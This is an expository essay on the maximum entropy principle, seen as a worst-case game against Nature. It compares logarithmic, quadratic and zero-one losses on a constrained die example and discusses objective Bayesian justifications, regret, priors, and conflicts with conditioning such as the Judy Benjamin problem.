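In the betting game, the odds determine the reference measure. If the casino pays o(x) for 1 on face x, the growth rate is the average of ln (o(x)Q(x)), so M(x) is 1/o(x). Kelly found that a gambler who knows the probabilities should stake in proportion to them, whatever the odds. A gambler who knows only the expected score has to take the odds into account, because the average of ln o(x) depends on the unknown die. For example, if the casino pays 3 for 1 on a six and 7.5 for 1 on the other faces, the safest stake on a six rises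 from 35% of the capital to 44%, and the guaranteed growth rate falls to about 0.039 nats.

### Short codes

Topsøe's version of the game is set in data compression, where the loss is the number of binary digits needed to record the throws. Each face gets a codeword, and no codeword may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. Such a code can have codeword lengths κ(1), …, κ(6) only if the sum of 2^(−κ(x)) is at most 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the numbers Q(x) = 2^(−κ(x)) form a probability distribution, and the expected codeword length is the expected logarithmic loss of Q in bits.

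The maxent code for the die uses 4.20 bits for a one and 1.52 bits for a six, with the lengths falling in equal steps in between. Its expected length is 1.614/ln 2, or about 2.33 bits a throw, for every die in C. A code that gives every face the same length uses log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits a throw, so the maxent code saves about 257,000 bits over a million throws.

Codewords in practice have whole numbers of bits, which complicates the guarantee. De Bie (2018), in *Explicit probabilistic models for databases and networks*, writes that a code based on the maxent distribution minimizes the worst-case expected length, and gives as an example Huffman's method, which finds the whole-bit code with the shortest expected length for a given distribution. For the maxent die, Huffman's method gives the faces 1 to 6 lengths of 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2. But if the true die shows 2 with probability 3/8 and 6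 with probability 5/8, this code takes 2.75 bits a throw on average. A simpler code with lengths of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 takes at most 2.5 bits on average for every die in C. So the claim is false for single throws, but it becomes nearly exact for long sequences. Giving a codeword to each possible block of n throws can keep the expected length per throw within 1/n bits of 2.33 bits.

Grünwald also connects the game to the *minimum description length* principle, according to which the best hypothesis is the one that permits the shortest description of the data. He showed in his thesis that maxent can count as a form of this principle, which gives people who already accept the principle a reason to accept maxent. But they value short codes as a sign of good inference, not because anyone loses something by using longer ones.

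### An entropy for every loss

Most forecasts do not end up in a compression program or a casino that lets winnings ride. Grünwald and Dawid therefore start from an arbitrary decision problem. The forecaster chooses an action a from some list, Nature reveals x, and the forecaster pays L(x, a). Writing L(P, a) for the expected loss under P, they define the entropy that belongs to this loss as

H(P) = min over a of L(P, a).

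This is the expected loss of someone who knows P and acts on it as well as possible. With logarithmic loss it is the entropy used so far, usually called Shannon entropy to tell it apart from the others. The table gives three other entropies and shows which die with an expected score of 4.5 maximizes each one.

| Loss | What the forecaster announces | Entropy | Die in C with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
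| Logarithmic | A distribution | −Σ P(x) ln P(x) | Maxent |
| Quadratic (Brier score) | A distribution | 1 − Σ P(x)² | Linear |
| Zero-one | One face | 1 − the largest P(x) | Equal chances on 3 to 6 |
| Squared error | A number | The variance of the score | Only 1 and 6 |

The last row is an extreme case, in which the task is to guess the score and the loss is the squared error. The best guess is the expected score, so the greatest possible expected loss is the greatest variance in C, which is 5.25 for the die with only ones and sixes. This die has very little Shannon entropy, and few people would choose it as an estimate of the unknown distribution. Yet maximizing the variance still leads to the sensible advice to announce 4.5.

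Grünwald and Dawid prove that, under fairly general conditions, the game has a saddle-point for these losses too. At the saddle-point, nature chooses a distribution P\* in C that maximizes the entropy associated with the loss, and the forecaster chooses an action that is both minimax and optimal against P\*. One can therefore minimize the worst-case loss by first finding P\*, then looking for a minimax action among those optimal against it.

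For this to hold with finitely many outcomes and a loss that is bounded above, C should be convex and closed, so that some distribution in C attains the maximum entropy. Also, if the losses of a sequence of actions converge to a pattern, there must be an action with exactly that pattern of losses. This is automatic when there are finitely many actions and the forecaster may choose among them at random. Logarithmic loss is unbounded, so it needs separate theorems. One of them requires the entropy to vary smoothly around its maximum, without a corner.

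Generalizing the equalizer proof gives a shortcut for constraints on expected values. The shortcut is to find an action that is best against some distribution in C and whose loss is a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained quantities. For the die, this loss has the form β₀ + β₁x. Its average is the same for every die in C, so the action is an equalizer and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

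A loss defines an entropy, and it is also possible to start from an entropy and find a loss. Grünwald and Dawid show how to take any finite concave function of the probabilities and construct a loss that has that function as its entropy. *On Experiments* (2025) shows that the slopes of an entropy determine the losses of all the actions that are best against some distribution. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) studies a continuous family of losses that machine-learning researchers use to train classifiers on data with wrong labels. The family ranges from logarithmic loss to an absolute-error loss proportional to 1 − Q(x). The entropies in between are closely related to the Tsallis entropies, which some physicists use in place of Shannon's.

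### The die under quadratic loss

The Brier score compares the announced probabilities with what happened, counting the face that came up as 1 and the others as 0, and adds up the squared differences. If x comes up, the loss is

1 − 2Q(x) + Σ Q(y)²,

where the sum runs over all six faces. For this to be linear in x, Q(x) itself has to be linear in x. The probabilities must add up to 1 and the expected score must be 4.5, which leaves only one possibility:

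Q(x) = (12x − 7)/210.

This is the linear forecast. Its expected loss is 0.776 against every die in C, and every other forecast has a larger worst case. The maxent forecast's worst case is 0.823, which occurs against the die that shows only 4 and 5.

The shortcut fails if the expected score is above 14/3, or about 4.67, because the linear formula gives a negative probability of rolling a one. Grünwald and Dawid met the same problem with the outcomes −1, 0 and 1, and solved it by dropping outcomes until the remaining probabilities were all zero or more. For a die with an expected score of 5, their method gives the scores 1 to 6 probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The safest forecast under quadratic loss thus gives ones and twos zero probability, although the constraint allows both. Under logarithmic loss, this forecast would incur an infinite loss if a one or two came up, but the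 Brier score is never more than 2.

### When only a correct guess counts

Kelly himself described a gambler who should not maximize the logarithm. The gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. If every face pays the same odds, that bet is on the most probable face, and his winnings depend only on how often he is right. His loss is in effect *zero-one loss*, which is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one.

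Now suppose he knows only that the expected score is 4.5. The entropy for zero-one loss is 1 minus the largest probability, so Nature chooses the die whose largest probability is as small as possible. If no face has a probability above c, and c is between 0.2 and 0.25, the expected score is at most 2 + 10c. (A die reaches this limit when faces 3 to 6 have probability c each and face 2 has the rest.) The limit equals 4.5 only at c = 0.25, so Nature's best move is the die with equal chances on 3, 4, 5 and 6, which has an entropy of 0.75.

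Against this die, the gambler will be right a quarter of the time if he guesses any face from 3 to 6. But the true die may be a different one. Whichever face he always guesses, the true die may never show it, so he has to guess at random.

If he guesses 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often, following the distribution just found, he can be right less often than if he rolled a fair die to choose his guess. Against the die that shows 2 with probability 3/8 and 6 with probability 5/8, he is right only 15.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% using the fair die. A minimax strategy is to guess 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the die shows one of these faces, x, he is right with probability (x − 2)/10. If it shows 1 or 2, he is right with probability zero, which is still at least (x − 2)/10. Since the mean of x is 4.5, his overall probability of being right is at least (4.5 − 2)/10,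 or 0.25, whatever the die. No strategy guarantees more, because nobody can be right more than a quarter of the time against a die that shows 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often.

The gambler can get the same result without randomizing by splitting the dollar into 10, 20, 30 and 40 cents on three, four, five and six. At 6 for 1, his expected return is then at least $1.50 for any die in C, compared with a minimum of about $1.22 for the maxent stakes. But if he reinvested, the new split would ruin him the first time a one or a two came up.

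Under logarithmic or quadratic loss, the only best reply to P\* is to announce P\*, so finding the distribution also determines the action. Under zero-one loss, guessing any of the four faces is a best reply, and so is any random choice among them. The minimax strategy is one of these best replies, but it must also leave Nature nothing to gain from switching to another die. If the gambler always guessed six, Nature would gain by making sixes rarer. The proportions from 0.1 to 0.4 remove that incentive, but a gambler who guesses six 40% of the time need not believe that a six has a probability of 0.4. Guessing 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 gives the same guarantee.

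The next table shows the worst-case expected loss over C for several sets of six numbers. For the first two losses the forecaster announces them as probabilities, and for zero-one loss the gambler uses them to choose a guess at random.

| Numbers for faces 1 to 6 | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxent | **1.614** | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Linear | 1.942 | **0.776** | 0.776 |
| Equal on 3 to 6 | infinite | 0.938 | 0.844 |
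| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 on 3 to 6 | infinite | 0.800 | **0.750** |
| Fair die | 1.792 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

A different distribution does best under each loss. The maxent distribution does better than the fair die in all three columns, so someone unsure of the loss would not do badly with it here. But that depends on how they use it. A gambler who treated it as the true distribution would always guess six, and could be wrong every time.

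### From probabilities to matrices

The general theorem does not require Nature to choose a probability distribution. In the extension by Wu and Farnia, Nature chooses a matrix ρ and the forecaster announces a matrix σ. The loss is −Tr(ρ ln σ), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The forecaster's best reply to ρ is ρ itself, and the resulting loss is the von Neumann entropy of ρ. Physicists use this entropy for quantum states, and machine-learning researchers use it to measure the diversity of a dataset. To keep the loss finite, Wu and Farnia require the eigenvalues to be above a small positive number. They also prove a matrix version of the equalizer result for linear constraints. Their general theorem also covers other losses, including a quadratic one.

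One experiment combined four existing image-recognition models, using the weights that maximized the von Neumann entropy. A simple classifier using the combination reached 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.8% for the best single model. This is a practical success, but it does not test the minimax property, which concerns the worst case of a different loss.

### Is Shannon entropy special?

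In the game, the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy is the safest forecast for someone whose loss is logarithmic. Someone with a quadratic loss has an equally good argument for a different distribution, based on the same information about the die. The game therefore does not support Jaynes's more general claim that maximizing Shannon entropy is the only way to avoid assuming more than one knows.

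With no constraint, logarithmic, quadratic and zero-one loss all lead to the fair die, but only because each treats the six faces alike. Constraining the expected score to be 4.5 breaks this symmetry, and the three losses then lead to three different dice.

One could still try to justify Shannon entropy by Hunter's argument that information should add up over independent events. That argument singles out −ln p as a measure of how much one learns, but it doesn't show that the loss from a bad forecast should be measured the same way. Grünwald and Dawid, who say they neither advocate nor criticize maxent, regard protection against the worst case as more fundamental than maximizing entropy. On this view, entropy is a means of finding the safest action, and which entropy to use depends on what the forecaster stands to lose. If someone has no bet to place or file to compress and wants to know what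 to believe about the die, they need a further argument for measuring the loss logarithmically.

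## Worst-case reasoning as a rule for rational belief

The maxent forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss, but concluding that a rational person should adopt it requires a further premise about which losses a rational person tries to avoid. Near the start of their paper, Grünwald and Dawid note that people who already accept worst-case reasoning may see the theorem as a justification of maxent. They warn that such reasoning is "not without problems of its own", and they do not defend it.

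In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013), the philosophers Landes and Williamson look for a rule for belief in general, not only for casinos and compression programs. They defend objective Bayesianism, the view that the evidence largely settles how strongly a person should believe something. On this view, degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, fit whatever the evidence shows about chances, and otherwise be no more extreme than the evidence demands. If higher entropy means less extreme beliefs, these three norms together amount to the maximum entropy principle.

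Philosophers had usually given each norm its own defence. If someone's betting odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. If someone keeps betting at odds that differ from a known chance, they are sure to lose in the long run. The defence of the norm against extreme beliefs was the game against Nature. Landes and Williamson were dissatisfied that these three defences rely on different kinds of loss, so they looked for a single argument.

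### The argument and its premises

Their argument has four premises:

1. Beliefs guide actions, and actions expose us to losses.
2. Evidence limits the chances to a set of distributions, to which we add all mixtures of its members if it is not already convex.
3. When we do not know what is at stake, we should assume that the loss is logarithmic.
4. It is irrational to hold beliefs with a greater worst-case expected loss than necessary.

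Frank Ramsey linked belief to loss when he wrote, "All our lives, we are in a sense betting." Someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run, and wastes the journey if it doesn't.

The reason for adding mixtures is clearest when a question is already settled but we do not know how. Suppose a coin has landed under a cup. The chance of heads is either 0 or 1, so someone whose degree of belief had to equal one of the possible chances would have to be certain of heads or certain of tails. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016), which compares two versions of objective Bayesianism, calls this result highly counterintuitive. With the mixtures included, one can believe in heads to degree 0.5, which matches none of the possible chances, as with the coin whose chance is 0.1 or 0.95.

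The premise about logarithmic loss rests on four conditions. First, the loss is zero when a person fully believes a truth. Second, the loss rises as the person's degree of belief in the truth falls. Third, it depends only on the degree of belief in that truth. Fourth, if the person treats two subjects as independent and a statement about each turns out to be true, the total loss is the sum of the two separate losses.

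Under these conditions, the loss from believing a truth to degree b must be −k ln b, where k is a positive constant, because only a logarithm turns products into sums, as in Hunter's argument about information. Hunter left open why losses should add up in this way, while Landes and Williamson assume that they do, as a condition on losses directly.

Of the four conditions, additivity restricts the penalty most. The penalty (1 − b)², for example, meets the other three but is not additive. If a person believes each of two independent truths to degree 0.5, and so their conjunction to degree 0.25, the penalty is 0.25 for each truth but 0.5625 for the conjunction, where additivity requires 0.5. Many real losses are not additive either. A pilot who thinks it unlikely that the left engine will fail, and independently unlikely that the right one will, loses little if only one fails but everything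 if both do.

Landes and Williamson could reply that the pilot knows the stakes. They accept that someone who knows the true loss should arguably minimize the worst case of that loss, and they use logarithmic loss only as a default for people who have no idea what losses their beliefs will lead to. But it is hard to see why we should be cautious about unknown chances and not about an unknown loss. On their view, we must prepare for the worst distribution in the set, yet we may pick one loss function that seems reasonable and ignore the rest, even though logarithmic, quadratic and zero-one loss lead to three different choices for the same die.

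They also suggest that the four conditions could describe how inaccurate a belief is, whatever losses it leads to. The logarithm would then be the correct measure of inaccuracy rather than a provisional guess about losses. This makes the default easier to defend, but it weakens the last premise. Someone who only wants accurate beliefs has less reason than an investor who could go bankrupt to focus on the worst case alone.

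### Entropy over every proposition

The proof for the die assumed that the forecaster announces a probability distribution. Landes and Williamson cannot assume this, because they want to derive it. They let a person attach a number from 0 to 1 to every proposition, including "a six", "an even number" and "at least a three", and require only that the numbers for mutually exclusive propositions add up to at most 1.

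If the penalty depended only on the six faces, a person could believe in each face to degree 1/6 and in "an even number" to degree 0.9 without paying for the inconsistency. Landes and Williamson therefore count losses over other *partitions* too. A partition is a list of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "even" and "odd". Each partition π gets a weight g(π), and the expected loss of beliefs B under the chances P is

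Σ g(π) Σ P(F) (−ln B(F)),

where the outer sum runs over the partitions and the inner one over the propositions F in each. When B equals P, this is the *generalized entropy* of P. Ordinary entropy gives weight 1 to the finest partition, the six separate faces, and no weight to any other.

Landes and Williamson prove that if every proposition belongs to at least one partition with positive weight, exactly one set of beliefs has the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the convex set of possible chances contains a distribution with the greatest generalized entropy, these beliefs are that distribution. They therefore obey the laws of probability, fit the evidence and maximize generalized entropy, so one argument yields all three norms.

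But the theorem does not cover ordinary entropy, which gives weight to only one partition, and different weights can lead to different beliefs. In one of their examples, two sentences, each true or false, make four possible states. If we number the states 1 to 4 and know only that the expected number is 1.7, ordinary maxent gives the first state a probability of 0.549. Equal weights on all partitions give 0.533, and equal weights on the two-way partitions alone give 0.519.

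One of Landes and Williamson's two reasons for favouring ordinary entropy is that it is a limiting case. The theorem applies if the finest partition has weight 1 and all the others have the same tiny weight. As that tiny weight shrinks to zero, the recommended beliefs approach the maxent distribution. They hold that a limit of rational beliefs is rational if the evidence allows it.

Their other reason is *language invariance*. Suppose a person learns a new sentence and has no evidence about it. Each of the four states splits into two, according to whether the new sentence is true or false, but this seems no reason to change the probabilities of the original states. Ordinary maxent still gives the first state 0.549. With equal weights on all partitions, its probability falls from 0.533 to 0.530, and with two-way partitions, from 0.519 to 0.502. Landes and Williamson conjecture, without proof,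 that among suitable weightings only those of ordinary entropy are language invariant.

Their conclusion is weaker than Jaynes's claim that anyone reasoning from partial information must use maxent. Beliefs need only be "sufficiently equivocal", partly because some sets have no member with maximum entropy. If we know that a coin favours tails, our degree of belief in tails can be as close to 0.5 as we like, but not exactly 0.5. A person may adopt any sufficiently equivocal beliefs that fit the evidence, and the maxent distribution is a natural choice among them.

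In *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages* (2015), Landes and Williamson extended the argument to languages that contain "all" and "some". Williamson's 2023 survey describes the resulting logic as a mature theory with many open questions. One concerns the minimax theorem, which so far covers only evidence that can be restated without "all" and "some". The survey defends the laws of probability with the older betting argument and uses worst-case loss only for the other two norms. It mentions the single argument for all three norms as something he and Landes have explored. *Invariant Equivocation* describes objective Bayesianism as "(still!) a minority view".

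### How likely is the worst case?

A chess player prepares for the opponent's best move because the opponent will look for it. No opponent chooses the die, so it is less clear why a forecaster should prepare for the worst one. The maxent forecaster's guarantee still holds, but one can accept that and doubt that the guarantee is worth having. The linear forecast for the die has a poor guarantee mainly because of a die that shows only ones and sixes. If such dice are very rare, a forecaster might reasonably accept a large loss against them in return for smaller losses against ordinary dice. The worst-case rule does not allow this trade, however rare the bad die is.

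Defenders can reply that anyone who knows such dice are rare has evidence beyond the expected score and should use it. That is reasonable, but it is unclear how the rule could use this evidence. A set of distributions only separates what is possible from what is impossible, and evidence that something is unlikely does not rule it out.

The obvious alternative is to average over the set instead of guarding against its worst member. Masterton, whose view *Invariant Equivocation* develops, gives every distribution in the set equal weight and takes the mean. If the chance of heads is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, he would believe in heads to degree 0.25, while maxent gives 0.5. He too maximizes entropy, but over the possible chances instead of the outcomes. *Invariant Equivocation* finds that his rule, unlike Williamson's, gives the same answers when sentences about the chances are added to the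 language. This is awkward for Williamson, since language invariance was one of the reasons for preferring ordinary entropy.

The two rules can give very different probabilities. Pittarelli (2013) considers two events with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. The probability that both occur can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the average is 0.05. Maxent treats the events as independent and gives 0.09.

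Averaging is also partly arbitrary, because "equal weight" depends on how one measures chances. Spreading the weight evenly over the odds of heads against tails, from 0 to 1, gives an average chance of heads of 0.307, rather than the 0.25 obtained by spreading it evenly over the chance itself. The worst-case rule needs no weights, which is probably its best defence against the objection that it ignores how likely the worst case is.

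### Keeping the whole set

Pittarelli would keep every distribution that fits the evidence rather than choose one. On this *imprecise probability* view, the whole set represents a person's beliefs. An action is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set.

In his example, someone is deciding whether to go to the beach. Going has a utility of 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while staying at home has a utility of 0.2 if it stays dry and 0.8 if it rains. Going is therefore better if the probability of rain is below 0.5, and staying is better if it is above. Evidence about the temperature puts the probability between 0.35 and 0.6, so both actions are admissible. Evidence about air pressure and humidity then puts it between 0.55 and 0.95. The person should now stay at home, and does not need to know where in that range the probability lies.

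A person who acted on the maxent distribution would always choose an admissible action. Pittarelli objects that they would also discard other admissible actions, one of which may be best under the true distribution. He considers it "neither necessary nor wise" to calculate single probabilities for a decision.

Landes and Williamson reply that people have to act even when several actions are admissible. They cite Keynes, who said that we do not know the price of copper in twenty years' time but must still make decisions that depend on it. They suggest that someone with imprecise beliefs could keep the whole set of distributions to describe their beliefs, and pick one with high entropy when they need to act. Williamson adds in a survey that the imprecise view is too weak as a logic, because it often lets one infer only that a conclusion's probability is between 0 and 1.

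Weak conclusions are a fault only if the evidence supports stronger ones. If the evidence allows the probability of a six to be anything from 0 to 0.7, a logic that yields a single number goes beyond it. Acting doesn't require a single distribution either. Someone who knows the stakes can look for the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set of distributions, as Grünwald and Dawid do. Choosing one distribution before knowing the stakes can lose the worst-case protection that justified the choice, as it would for the gambler who is paid only for correct guesses.

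### Loss or regret

Worst-case reasoning need not lead to maxent, because it can be applied to regret instead of expected loss. The expected loss L(P, Q) is the sum of the entropy H(P), which nobody could avoid, and the relative entropy D(P‖Q), which is called the *regret* in this setting. Haussler (1996) proved in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy* that the minimax and maximin values are always equal in the game where the forecaster's loss is the regret. Grünwald and Dawid say that regret is often more natural to minimize in statistical problems. In data compression, it is the number of extra bits a code uses because its designer did not know the source. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025), for example, uses regret to judge predictors.

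Consider again the coin whose chance of heads, θ, is between 0 and 0.5. A forecaster who announces a probability q for heads has an expected loss of

−θ ln q − (1 − θ) ln (1 − q).

If q is below 0.5, the expected loss increases with θ, so the worst case is the fair coin, which gives a loss of −½ ln (q(1 − q)). Raising q lowers this loss until q reaches 0.5, where it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If q is above 0.5, the worst case is a coin that never lands heads, which gives a loss of −ln (1 − q), and this is more than ln 2. The minimax choice is therefore q = 0.5.

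To find the regret, we subtract the coin's entropy. The result is a convex function of θ (it curves upwards), so its greatest value is at one of the ends. At θ = 0 the regret is −ln (1 − q), which increases with q. At θ = 0.5 it is −½ ln (q(1 − q)) − ln 2, which decreases as q rises towards 0.5. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

−ln (1 − q) = −½ ln q − ½ ln (1 − q) − ln 2.

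Collecting terms gives 1 − q = 4q, so q = 0.2. The regret is then at most ln 1.25, or 0.223 nats.

| Probability announced for heads | Largest expected loss | Largest regret | Expected loss averaged evenly over θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (minimax loss, maxent) | **0.693** | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 (average of the set) | 0.837 | 0.288 | **0.562** |
| 0.2 (minimax regret) | 0.916 | **0.223** | 0.570 |

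For someone whose main fear is losing money, 0.5 is a more cautious probability for heads than 0.2. If a casino pays 2 for 1 on either side of the coin, a bettor who stakes half the capital on each side gets it all back on every toss. A bettor who stakes 20% on heads and 80% on tails multiplies the capital by 0.4 when heads comes up and by 1.6 when tails does. If the coin is fair, this second bettor loses about 20% a round in the long run.

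But this caution makes it useless to learn that heads is never the likelier side, because a person who knew nothing about the coin would also announce 0.5. If the coin never lands heads, the cautious bettor keeps the original capital, the bettor who chose 0.2 gains 60% a round, and someone who knew the coin would double their money every round. Announcing 0.2 gives a smaller expected loss than announcing 0.5 whenever the chance of heads is below about 0.339, which is roughly two thirds of the permitted range.

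The contrast is sharper over many tosses. Suppose the forecaster must choose a plan in advance, but each announcement can depend on earlier results. The plan with the smallest worst-case total loss is to announce 0.5 every time, even after a hundred tails in a row, because the worst case is a fair coin, whose past tosses don't help predict the next one. A forecaster who minimizes regret instead learns from earlier tosses. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) cites the standard result that with one unknown parameter, a Bayesian forecaster's total regret is about half the logarithm of the number of predictions, plus a constant. For 1,000 tosses, that is about 3.5 nats plus the constant. If the chance of heads is 0.2, announcing 0.5 throughout leads to a total regret of 193 nats.

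Williamson would not keep announcing a probability of 0.5 after a hundred tails, because he treats the tosses as new evidence about the chance. In his survey, a person first uses a sample to find a range for the chance and then maximizes entropy within it. This still favors the edge of the range, so if the sample puts the chance between 0.7 and 0.8, his rule gives 0.7, while minimax regret gives about 0.751.

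Minimizing worst-case regret also leads to a forecast other than maxent for the die with an expected score of 4.5. The maxent forecaster's loss is the same against every die in the constraint set, so their regret is greatest against the die with the least entropy, which shows 5 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8. That regret is 1.237 nats. A forecast that mixes 10% of this die's distribution with 90% of the maxent distribution has a regret of at most 1.16 nats against any die in the set.

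Total loss may well be what matters to a bettor or in a compression program. For a rule of belief, regret seems the better measure, especially if we read the loss as inaccuracy. A person who believes in heads to degree 0.5 when the coin is fair has made no mistake, yet their expected inaccuracy is 0.693 nats, all of it due to the coin. Regret leaves out this unavoidable part, which is the entropy of the true distribution, and measures only how far the belief is from the truth. An argument that starts from avoidable loss therefore seems to lead to regret.

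### A game for choosing priors

In the regret game, Nature's best strategy is to choose the coin at random. For the coin above, with probability 0.6 Nature picks one that never lands heads, and with probability 0.4 it picks a fair one, so the overall probability of heads is 0.2. A distribution over an unknown chance before any data come in is called a *prior*, and Bayes's theorem uses the data to turn it into a *posterior*. Nature's choice is the prior that maximizes the *mutual information* between the chance and the outcome, which is how much one can expect to learn about the chance from seeing the outcome.

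Vangala (2025), in *Bayesimax Theory*, uses a different game to choose a prior. A player sees some data and names a prior, which is combined with the data by Bayes's theorem to give a posterior. The player's loss is minus the logarithm of the posterior density at the true value of the unknown quantity. A player who already has a prior does best to name it. A player without one can name the prior that minimizes the worst-case expected loss, and Vangala argues that this prior can reasonably be called uninformative because minimax reasoning ignores prior information.

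Under suitable conditions, the minimax prior is the one that leaves the most uncertainty after the data, on average. With Θ for the unknown quantity and X for the data, it maximizes

H(Θ | X) = H(Θ) − I(Θ; X),

where H(Θ) is the entropy of the prior and I(Θ; X) is the mutual information. A maxent prior maximizes H(Θ) alone. The *reference priors* that many statisticians use maximize I(Θ; X), as Nature does in the regret game. Vangala's game therefore penalizes the very quantity that the regret game rewards.

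For a coin about which nothing is known, the maxent prior spreads its weight evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1. Vangala's prior is close to this if only one toss is planned, but it concentrates around 0.5 as the number of planned tosses grows. With 100 tosses planned, it has the same effect as having already seen about eleven tosses, half of them heads. If all 100 tosses then land tails, the estimated chance of heads is 5.0%, compared with 1.0% under the even prior. In his simulations with 100 tosses, estimates based on his prior were most accurate for chances near 0.5 and got worse towards 0 and 1, while those based on the even prior improved towards the extremes.

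It seems odd to call this prior uninformative, because it favours fair coins, and does so more strongly the more data one plans to collect. Vangala lists this dependence on sample size among the theory's limitations. He also notes that the prior can change with the scoring rule or with how one expresses the unknown quantity, and that in many realistic problems no such prior exists.

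## Where maximum entropy and conditioning disagree

So far the forecaster has had all the information before choosing a distribution. When more arrives later, probability theory already has a rule for it, called *conditioning*. Someone who learns that an event B has happened should replace the probability of any other event A with

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose a forecaster holds the maxent distribution for the die with an expected score of 4.5 and then learns that the throw was even. Conditioning removes the odd faces and keeps the even faces in the same proportions, so two, four and six get probabilities of 0.13, 0.28 and 0.59.

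Minimizing relative entropy from the old distribution gives the same answer. If M is the old distribution and the only constraint is that B has probability 1, every P that satisfies it has

D(P‖M) = D(P‖M(· | B)) − ln M(B),

which is smallest when P is the conditional distribution M(· | B). The old constraint no longer applies, because 4.5 was the expected score before the throw and not the expected score among even results.

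Maxent and conditioning can disagree when the new information is about probabilities. For example, "the expected score of a die roll is 4.5" does not correspond to any set of faces, so a forecaster who lists only the six faces as possible outcomes cannot condition on it. Maxent can use it directly, but critics have argued since 1971 that its result conflicts with conditioning even if the forecaster extends the list to include such statements.

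### The Friedman-Shimony result

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony discussed a physical system with n possible states, whose energies are E₁, …, Eₙ. Without further information, maxent gives each state a probability of 1/n. If we learn that the expected energy is ε, maxent gives an exponential distribution instead. But if we conditioned on what we learned, the original probability of each state would have to be the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely we thought each value of ε was. Friedman (1973) restates the result in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*. Maxent's probabilities meet this condition only if we were certain from the start that ε would equal (E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n.

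The die shows why. With no constraint, the probability of "three or four" is 1/3. Once we learn the expected score, maxent leaves this probability at 1/3 if the expected score is 3.5. Otherwise it lowers the probability, to 0.280 at 4.5 for example, because it shifts probability towards one or the other end of the die's range. If a forecaster updates by conditioning, her current probability must be the average of her possible updated ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Since none of these is above 1/3, their average can be 1/3 only if she is certain that the updated probability will be 1/3. So a forecaster who starts with the fair die must have been certain that the expected score would be 3.5.

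Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that the result shows that maxent is consistent with Bayes's theorem. In their view, "the expected score is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that the two statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts maxent. Someone with good evidence that a die's expected score is 3.5 knows something that someone who has never seen the die does not.

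Gage and Hestenes pointed out that equal probabilities already imply the expected value of 3.5. That is true, but estimating 3.5 is not the same as being certain that the estimate is right. Friedman objected that if it were, it would be hard to see how evidence could ever change an expected value.

He also considered evidence that only places the expected value within a range. For the die, maxent returns equal probabilities if the range includes 3.5, and otherwise sets the expected value to the end of the range nearest 3.5. We could avoid the conflict only if we were certain that the range would include 3.5, and then maxent would return equal probabilities every time.

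The proof is sound, but it assumes that the forecaster already had probabilities for the possible evidence. A defender of maxent can deny this, since the outcomes under consideration are the six faces and don't include statements about expected scores. The denial is less convincing if the forecaster knows that a measurement is coming and wonders what it will show.

### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the conflict with a story in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin is lost on an army exercise. She thinks she is equally likely to be in blue or red territory. Each territory has two equally likely halves, one belonging to a headquarters company and the other to a second company. Her own headquarters radios that, if she is in red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's half, and then the radio fails. The problem is to find the probability she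 should now assign to being in blue territory.

Van Fraassen put the question to many audiences, and *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) reports that people overwhelmingly answered 1/2. With this answer, each half of blue keeps its probability of 1/4, and the halves of red get 3/8 and 1/8.

Minimum relative entropy gives a different answer. Because the four areas start with equal probabilities, we can simply maximize entropy. Let b be the probability of blue. Nothing in the message distinguishes the halves of blue, so each gets b/2, while the halves of red get 3(1 − b)/4 and (1 − b)/4. The entropy is then

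−b ln b − (1 − b) ln (1 − b) + b ln 2 + (1 − b)r,

where r = −¾ ln ¾ − ¼ ln ¼ = 0.562 is the entropy of the split within red. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b/(1 − b) = 2/eʳ = 2/1.755, and so b = 0.533.

In effect, blue still counts as two equally likely places, but red now counts as only 1.755. Any odds other than even raise the probability of blue, whichever half of red they favour. Van Fraassen found it hard not to suspect that Judy, alarmed that she might be near the enemy's headquarters, had begun to "indulge in wishful thinking".

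The joke illustrates a serious problem. Suppose Judy knows that headquarters is about to give her odds of 3 to 1 for one half of red over the other, but she doesn't know which half it will favour. Either message will raise her probability of blue to 0.533. Before the message, she thinks 50 cents is a fair price for selling a ticket that pays one euro if she is in blue. Afterwards, she thinks 53 cents is a fair price for buying it back. She loses three cents wherever she is, and she could have foreseen the loss.

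Conditioning never produces a rise in probability that is certain in advance. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern credit Teddy Seidenfeld with showing in 1986 that conditioning cannot reproduce the minimum relative entropy answer to Judy's problem in any larger space of possibilities. For simpler messages, which assign probabilities to two overlapping events, they found that the two methods agree essentially only in trivial cases.

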